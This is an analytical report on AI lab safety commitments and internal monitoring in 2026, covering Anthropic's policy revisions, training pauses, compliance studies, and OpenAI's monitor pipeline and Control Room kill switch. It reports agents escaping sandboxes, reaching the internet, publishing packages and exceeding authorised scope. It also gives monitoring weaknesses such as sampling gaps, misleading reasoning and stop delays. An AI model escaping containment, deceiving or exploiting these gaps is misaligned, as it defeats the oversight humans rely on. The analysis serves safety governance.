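Futurism also notes that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company an ultimatum to loosen its restrictions on military use. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to Hegseth. Their dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the rewrite did not address, and Anthropic's archive shows that the company had already set at least one of the Roadmap's new goals by February 19.

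Outsiders learn the least from the approval process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The steps are the same whether a change tightens the policy or loosens it. Outsiders would learn more from an independent opinion published before the change took effect.

A company could remove much of the doubt by rating its next model under both the old and new wording of a threshold. In May 2026, for example, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". If the next model falls below both thresholds, the revision made no immediate difference. If it crosses only the old threshold, the company should have to explain why that threshold was wrong.

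Weaker consequences may make a company more candid about danger. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. In November it declared the research threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before any released model had reached it. The weaker consequences may have made this easier to admit, although the company was also about to sell shares and faced legal risk if it misled investors. A good rule should reward early disclosure and still require something substantial afterwards.

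### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November, both companies gave up time that their published rules mostly let them keep.

| Action | Length | What came before | Written rule or leaders' choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Hugging Face attack | Leaders' choice |
| Anthropic halts external hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks, reported August 31 | Its own models' break-ins | Leaders' choice |
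| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, after September 20 | An agent's escape to the internet | Leaders' choice, though a rule pointed the same way |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release cancelled | Poor results in internal safety tests | Partly a rule |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Leaders' choice |

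When OpenAI paused in August, it had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, so the clause that requires a halt didn't apply. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

The September case was less clear. OpenAI had by then rated Astra Critical, so its framework required adequate safeguards even during development. A research model's escape from an isolated training environment was good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI could therefore have based its halt on its own rule. But the framework doesn't set conditions for restarting after an escape, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide how long the halt should last. IT之家 reports that it lasted 11 days.

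The shelved release comes closest to a rule working as intended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a release, though OpenAI judges whether they are adequate. OpenAI also told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay launches. The delay was moderate. On November 17, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

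Anthropic's delay is the only one of the five that did not follow an incident or a failed test. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

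Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The delay is probably real, because the company had already described it to investors in its October 26 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. How much it hurt the company is much less certain. Anthropic released two new models on November 9, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though a change in stock indexes that day may explain some of the rise.

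OpenAI paused training twice in two months, for about 25 days in total, and Anthropic chose a six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to agree. These actions are good evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. They also weaken Anthropic's February argument, at least for short delays. Anthropic's prospectus still takes the older position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company won't slow the frontier on its own.

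These actions are weaker evidence that the labs' commitments work. A capability threshold is supposed to stop a company before something goes wrong, but four of the five actions came after something had gone wrong. Leaders chose most of these pauses without having promised them, so the public could not have held the companies to them. A different chief executive or a closer race could lead to a different choice.

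Amodei has since made something like a new promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out if he were wrong. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 promise depended on tests and named safeguards, which outsiders could at least argue about.

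*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also adopted a small new rule to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. But the wait has a fixed length, so the company has less reason to abandon it under pressure than it had with a pause of unknown length. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is also considering another revision of its policy, to keep people in control of how it develops new models.

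## How far have labs done what they said they would do?

Labs have kept their safety promises unevenly, and outsiders know much more about what the labs published than about what they did. A study of 16 companies' own publications found evidence that, on average, they had done about half of what they promised the White House. Cases from 2025 and 2026 include late documents, missing results and a reply in which Google pointed to tests of the wrong model. In another case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model that exceeded a numerical limit it had published six days earlier.

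### Three studies with different questions

Only one of the three main studies directly checks whether companies acted on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight commitments that the companies made between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. It splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

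The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. A low score doesn't always mean a broken promise. The first seven companies, for example, made commitments only about models more powerful than any then available.

Companies scored worst on protecting the weights of their models, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 got no points. Stolen weights are dangerous because a thief can run the model without its safeguards. But companies also have more reason to say little about this subject than about any other, since a description of their defences could help an attacker. Some of the 11 also build few models themselves.

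In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the companies promise in the first place. They worked mainly at SaferAI, a research organisation, and scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the highest score that any of the 12 frameworks got on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is in things that some AI company has already promised to do.

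The gap was largest in governance, where a company that combined the best practices would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% for saying how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

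The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest of the three. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers much more than whether the companies kept their promises, including their military work and whether they endorsed a public statement about superintelligence.

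| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can companies show that they did what they promised? | How much do their frameworks promise? | How responsibly do they behave overall? |
| Sample | 16 companies | 12 frameworks | 9 companies |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications | Text of the frameworks | Public material and a company survey |
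| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Average of 53% | Median of 18% | Median of D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Anthropic's rewritten policy is part of this wider pattern. Withdrawing promises can also make a company's record look better. If a company that has kept six of ten promises withdraws three of the other four, its compliance rate rises from 60% to 86% even though its conduct hasn't changed.

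Stelling and colleagues likewise found that some frameworks had become weaker or less specific between versions, without a clear justification.

### What silence can hide

All three studies depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. In Wang and colleagues' study, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without reporting it. Suppose one company does 24 of the 30 things on the list and publicly documents 15, while another does 16 and documents them all. The second company scores higher, 53% to 50%, despite doing eight fewer things.

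The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and journalism so that each company would control its own score. This treated the companies alike, but a news report that a company had ignored its own policy could not lower its score. Stelling and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their study, since a written commitment may not reflect what a company does.

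The Future of Life Institute tried to fill this gap with a survey on topics such as internal deployment and whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they took the top five places in the index. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to describe them, but answering the survey also helps a company's grade directly because it is one of the 37 indicators. The answers are also self-reported, so they add information but not independent confirmation.

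OpenAI's result shows how much such an assessment can miss. The index ranked OpenAI first for assessing risk because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with several outside testers. The index stopped collecting evidence about a week after one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reach the internet from a closed sandbox, but the reviewers had no way to know about this. OpenAI may well have deserved the top place for its published tests, but the grade could not show that the company wasn't monitoring some of its riskiest tests.

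### Google's answer about the wrong model

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use the update immediately, but Google published no safety results alongside it.

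Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google about this. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those three months earlier in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

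A week after the update, Google announced a new model in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and called it the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. So subscribers had apparently been using the new model before it was announced, while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

Google corrected its first statement. It then said, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, that the framework had not strictly required new tests, but that it had run some anyway and would share them. The claim that new tests weren't required is hard to accept. The clause refers to performance, and a rise of more than 50 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 looks material on any ordinary reading, even though the benchmark doesn't measure danger.

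While people still believed that Deep Think was the old model with more computing time, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown offered a better defence of Google. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computing power a user spends on each answer. He said anyone willing to pay could already have got similar results from Gemini 3 Pro, so labs should test every model at high spending from the start. Mowshowitz replied that making such results cheap and easy to get also makes them easier to misuse. Brown's argument is a good criticism of how labs test, but it became a much weaker defence of Google once people learned that Deep Think was a new model.

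The later reports were reassuring. Mowshowitz writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no alert level that Gemini 3 Pro had not already reached, and that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than 3.1 Pro once Google took its higher cost into account. Only Google knows when it ran the extra tests. If it ran them before the launch, as its second reply implies, it did the important safety work on time, and its failures were giving a false answer and publishing late.

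Google had been late before. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without its model card, the short safety document it publishes instead of a long system card. Google said then, too, that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The same article notes that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research weeks after launch.

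### xAI's missed deadline and broken limit

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would set danger limits for their most advanced models. The Midas Project (2025) reported the following February that most of them had not fully kept the promise. xAI had by then published only a draft framework (2025), which applied to future models "not currently in development", and had promised an updated version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May that xAI had not released the update on time.

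xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published the framework and a model card for Grok 4 on August 20. The framework came about three months after the date promised in the draft and six months after the Seoul deadline.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contained something rare in such documents, a number that outsiders could check. The company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below one in two. MASK asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and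 then contradicts it.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model the company was releasing. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for programming, it was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and few people would use it as a general assistant.

Judging by the text of the framework and the model card, xAI broke its rule, because the framework made no exception for programming models or weaker ones. The card says the model can serve as a general chat model through xAI's API, and xAI ran the MASK test through that API. The score therefore applies to a use that xAI was selling, even if it expected few customers for it.

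*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion but argues that the rule was nearly worthless anyway. It says a model that tells a tourist what the zoo's marketing department wants the tourist to hear is following instructions, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. The limit of one in two is also lenient, because refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies. According to the post, an older model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. The newsletter AI Lab Watch carried the post a week later and reported that xAI had not replied.

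This argument is convincing, so the breach probably didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe much. But it is still informative about xAI, which had chosen the test and the limit itself. Both were easy to meet by its critics' standards, and xAI released the model anyway without acknowledging the conflict.

xAI's later models came in just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a product page, gives that model a rate of 47%, and Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) was using a modified version of MASK, which makes comparison with the old limit less certain. Then the number disappeared from the rule for accepting risk. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, that rule refers to risk tiers and safety margins but names no MASK score, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment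 based on all the available evidence". The change may have improved a bad measure, but an outsider can no longer check a release against it.

A second number in the 2025 framework received less attention. xAI promised to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test of biology and chemistry. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a broader test covering serious crimes. The card gives no result for the restricted questions, so xAI may have run that test and passed, or it may not have run it.

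### When did Anthropic deploy Mythos publicly?

The case against Anthropic depends on what it means to "publicly" deploy a model. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from February 24, 2026, applied when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic then had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. It published this for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it announced the model, but a group of partner companies had already been using Mythos for weeks.

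*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that the discussion was due when those partners got access. The April release went only to the partners and about 40 more organisations, not to the general public. Yet Anthropic's system card cited the clause on public deployment to explain why the company was publishing the discussion. The post argues that if giving access to 40 selected organisations counts as public deployment, giving it earlier to the partners should count too. Those partners ran so much of the internet's infrastructure that a misaligned model could have done more damage there than almost anywhere else.

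A commenter replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic published before it had to. The passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter rejected this defence because Anthropic wrote the ambiguous rule and could have written a clear one.

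The critic's reading fits the documents somewhat better, because it explains why Anthropic cited the clause in April. But that reading rests on one passage in a system card, and the policy did not define the term. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

The post also considers a weaker charge, that Anthropic published a required discussion of Mythos too late, but leaves it open. Anthropic had to publish the discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The discussion appeared 42 days after staff began using Mythos on February 24, but the policy set no deadline for determining whether a model posed such risks. Anthropic described the risk from Mythos as very low but higher than for earlier models, which might or might not count as significant.

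The author concedes that neither delay matters much for the risk of catastrophe, but thinks that a company that can't follow a simple checklist will struggle with harder judgements later. That is plausible, though Anthropic may have been late with a document its rules required and still held back a model, Mythos, that those rules would have let it sell. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the system card as saying that the decision not to release Mythos generally did not stem from the policy's requirements.

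### What an outsider can catch

The cases fall into five types. In three, the promised work was late, missing or done on the wrong model. In the fourth, the meaning of the commitment is disputed. The fifth is xAI's high score, which is separate because nobody disputes what the limit meant.

| Type | Cases | What an outsider can see | What only an insider can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | xAI's framework; Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | The promised date and the actual one | Whether the safety work was late too |
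| Missing | Grok 4's safety report at launch; xAI's result on restricted questions | That the company has published nothing | Whether it ran the tests, and what they found |
| Done on the wrong model | Google's answer about Deep Think | A mismatch, if the company later identifies the model | Which model is running, and when staff tested it |
| Over a stated limit | Grok Code Fast 1 | The breach, if the company publishes the score | Whether an unpublished score broke the limit |
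| Disputed in meaning | Anthropic's early access to Mythos; OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The wording of the rule and some of the dates | What the company decided, when, and why |

Outsiders can detect a late document from dates alone. Detecting the other types depends increasingly on what the company discloses. The Deep Think case came to light because Google announced what the mode ran on. Without that announcement, the first answer might have gone unchallenged. If a company never announces a research model, nobody outside the company could notice a mismatch.

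A company can therefore look worse for being candid. xAI's breach is the clearest in the table because xAI published both a precise limit and the score that exceeded it. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without breaking any rule. If outsiders penalise clear breaches but not vague promises, they will encourage companies to write vague promises.

Labs can also change documents after publishing them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the first version of Grok 4's model card cited testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. A day or two later, xAI removed the reference without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. The card still claimed that third-party tests had found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at hacking. xAI handled a later correction better. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a list of changes,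 so readers without the first version can see that xAI corrected its results on MASK and several other tests five days after publication.

Gallagher concludes from cases like these that labs set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases fit that conclusion, but they can't show how often this happens, because the Midas Project looks for violations and a test that a lab completes on time attracts no attention. To estimate how often labs keep their commitments, someone would have to list every commitment that came due in a given period and check each one, including those that leave no public trace.

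Some of the most important failures leave no such trace. Until OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, no public document recorded that its on-call staff had let a test continue after finding agents communicating between sandboxes. Pressure on the people who judge a model is just as hard to see. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He was in a position to judge, but someone who had only the system card could not tell whether a finding was careful or influenced by the pressure.

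## What monitoring inside the lab would keep the rules tied to the research?

A lab needs to know which jobs are running on its computers, see what the models are doing, and have someone who must respond when a model breaks a limit. That person needs the power to stop the job, and what they learn has to reach the people who write the rules. OpenAI has built or announced most of these parts since August 2026. It can now detect some escapes within minutes and cut off a model within 35 seconds of deciding to. But reaching that decision has taken much longer, and OpenAI has introduced many of the new practices outside its main framework.

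### A list of every job

The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in ran without the monitors that OpenAI was using elsewhere. To notice such a gap, a lab needs a complete list of the jobs it is running to compare with the jobs it is monitoring.

OpenAI keeps such a list in Control Room, a central system it announced on November 9. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a job can be a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier. If a model will act as an agent in the job, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case.

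A researcher could still leave a job off the list by running a separate copy of the software that produces a model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI continuously searches for such copies, partly with AI agents. OpenAI has not published an independent assessment of whether researchers can still get around the system.

Even a complete list can go out of date through practical drift. If a colleague copies a registered job and adds a network connection, the copy has a valid identifier, but its safety case describes the original. To catch this, the lab has to compare what each job can reach with what its safety case allows, and stop the job if they differ.

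### What a safety case for training must show

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI labs did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that each case applies to a given context, so a case written for a sealed network doesn't cover the same model with internet access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it.

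OpenAI's guidelines of September 29 apply the idea to reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express describes three parts:

- *Alignment training.* The lab checks its training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, so that it doesn't reward models for exploits. Its graders penalise attempts to hack the test environment. It also tracks whether models recognise tests, and sets limits that block a run.
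- *Containment.* The lab attacks its own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, then repairs what it finds.
- *Monitoring.* A live system looks for misconduct and alerts someone on call. The lab stores transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which protects the evidence from both agents and careless staff.

Checking the tasks might have caught the impossible spreadsheet task that started the trouble in May.

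In October OpenAI added large-scale attacks on its own environment to the evidence it uses in safety cases. The training environment still had a few outbound connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's attacking agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. But OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors.

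These results support containment and monitoring together much better than containment alone. A safety case based on them would no longer hold if someone switched off the monitors, even if the sandbox didn't change. So the approval should lapse automatically when a monitor stops working.

It should also lapse as the model improves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

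The guidelines recommend that several senior managers review each case and that any one of them be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. A veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to make recommendations, but all these managers work for a company that wants the run to succeed.

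OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives the people who want the run a personal reason to make it safe. But penalising them for the number of incidents would also give them a reason to report fewer. Judging them on how quickly they found, stopped and reported a problem would be better.

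### Watching what the agents do

A powerful model could read everything an agent writes, but this is expensive. OpenAI therefore begins with cheap checks and spends more computing power on suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system, which OpenAI published on October 29:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes examine the numbers inside a model as it works. OpenAI sets them to flag anything that might be a problem, so they raise many false alarms.
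2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent reads more of the history and reconstructs what happened. One version looks for security incidents that need a quick response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
4. In sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person.

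The reviewing model does chain-of-thought monitoring, which means it checks the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. This works well when the agent states its intentions, as the model that posted to GitHub did. It can fail when the reasoning is misleading, so the network logs in the last step are useful.

OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. Because a persistent agent can work for hours in a single turn, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

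Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It monitors most work on weaker models that it still ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. A hacking test like the one in July should therefore no longer go unnoticed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. A lab under pressure could therefore save a lot of computing power by narrowing the coverage.

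Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay, and OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. The September 20 escape was a fairer test because it was new to the monitors. They raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent contacted an outside chatbot.

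### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if serious misconduct is rare. Suppose a lab has a million agent runs, 100 of which contain serious misconduct, and its monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would then flag 90 runs correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct | 100 | 90 |
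| No serious misconduct | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,090 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are for bad runs. The monitor rarely flags any given harmless run, but there are almost 10,000 harmless runs for every bad one.

If each alert takes one person half an hour to investigate, all of them will take 545 hours. If the million runs happen in a week, that is full-time work for about 14 people, not counting cover for nights, holidays and sudden bursts of alerts. The workload can also grow faster than the staff. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

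A tired reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be correct about 92% of the time. Each harmless alert makes the next one easier to dismiss, which is how the normalisation of deviance could take hold in a lab. The lab has to fix this by giving reviewers fewer and better alerts, since telling them to pay attention won't work.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alerts that people must investigate. Suppose an investigating agent reviews the 1,090 alerts, passes on 95% of the real ones and rejects 95% of the false ones. People would then receive about 136 alerts, about 63% of them real, and could investigate them in 68 hours. However, the system would miss 14 or 15 serious cases instead of 10. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both read the same misleading reasoning, the second may reject the cases that most need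 attention.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on the kind of job. If one run in 100 contained serious misconduct, the same monitor's alerts would be real about 90% of the time, even without the second check. In July's hacking test, misconduct was far more common than one run in 10,000. Staff tend to expect strange behaviour in a hacking test, so they may be slower to worry about it, but an alert from such a test is more likely to be real than one from ordinary office work. A lab should tell its responders roughly how often alerts from each kind of job have turned out to be real.

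Random checks on runs without alerts can reveal a common type of misconduct that the monitor overlooks, but they rarely find the last few cases. If the monitor missed 10 bad runs, a random 5% sample of the unflagged runs would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Finding no misconduct in the sample therefore doesn't show that rare misconduct is absent.

### From an alert to a decision

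In August OpenAI set deadlines for its responders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

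The September escape tested this arrangement. A reviewer acknowledged the alert after about three minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

The run ended about 162 minutes after the agent's request, and a person at OpenAI knew about the alert for about 147 of those minutes. The August deadline appears to cover violations like an escape to the internet, so staff apparently stopped the run about two hours late.

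The guidelines that OpenAI published nine days later recommend an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped on September 20, when somebody acknowledged the alert in three minutes, or on June 27, when staff responded but let the test continue. A better rule would pause the job unless a named person records a reason to let it run, so the job would also pause if staff were confused.

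Even if everyone meets the deadlines, 90 minutes can pass between an agent's action and the end of the staff's assessment. The agent might act just after a half-hourly check, the alert might take another 30 minutes, and staff might use their full 30 minutes to assess it. The model that posted to GitHub needed only about an hour to find a way out. For an escape, the monitor should stop the job first and let people decide whether to restart it. The Insider reports that the monitors on OpenAI's frontier training runs can now order a stop themselves.

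The person who decides should not be someone who is waiting for the job's results. In OpenAI's earlier system for long sessions, the user was in that position. The company's most urgent alerts now go to the security and training teams, but when two teams get an alert, each can assume the other is handling it. One person on each shift should have the final say and be able to stop an expensive run without asking a manager who needs the run to finish.

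Whether they use that power depends partly on how the company treats people who stop a run and turn out to be wrong. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that the industry needs to change its culture as well as its rules. Thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that determined people can get around any set of rules. But a rule can still make caution easier by making a pause the default, so that a nervous responder doesn't have to justify it.

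### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room uses the list of jobs as a switch. The inference engine, the software that runs a model and produces its output, has to get permission from the central service:

1. The researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives its identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model produces the output.
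4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which records the job as terminated.
5. The engine then refuses every further request with that identifier, even if the job uses several models.

Jobs make so many requests that the engines keep recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request afresh. A stopped job can therefore continue for up to 35 seconds, until its old permission expires. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

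If Control Room fails or comes under attack, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to its frontier research, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days. An attacker therefore can't free a model by disabling Control Room, but a fault can halt research across the company. That gives frustrated staff a reason to build a way around the system, which makes OpenAI's searches for such bypasses more important.

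OpenAI put the switch in the inference engines because many teams write its research code and change it often. A stop command in each team's code might be buggy or missing. The company maintains far fewer versions of the inference software. The switch can also stop a job even if an agent has taken control of the computer running it.

However, Control Room stops only the model's output. Other parts of the job can continue, and so can anything the agent has already left elsewhere, such as the scripts that OpenAI's agents installed in July or the package that Mythos 5 published. Control Room also can't switch off an outside chatbot that an agent has reached, as happened in September. After a stop, responders still have to search for programs, accounts and stolen credentials.

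CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, how many of those stops followed false alarms, or any independent tests of Control Room's speed. The design is sound and would be very useful for stopping hundreds of agents at once. But in September, it could have saved OpenAI a lot of time only if a person or a monitor had given the order to stop sooner.

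### From one incident to a changed rule

When a job is stopped, the lab should keep a record that other teams can find before they approve similar work. In July, the people leading OpenAI's response had no such record of the agents' message board.

In September, OpenAI created a formal framework for reporting misalignment, under which any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask the company to disclose it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether to publish a case. Each report includes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company can publish before it has fully solved the problem. It admitted that it had often waited until it had several cases to report together.

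California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and deception by a model that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so an intrusion into a statistics portal may not qualify. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a lab that doesn't look at its records can go months without missing it. An internal deadline should run from the first alert, and the lab should be required to warn an affected organisation before the investigation is complete.

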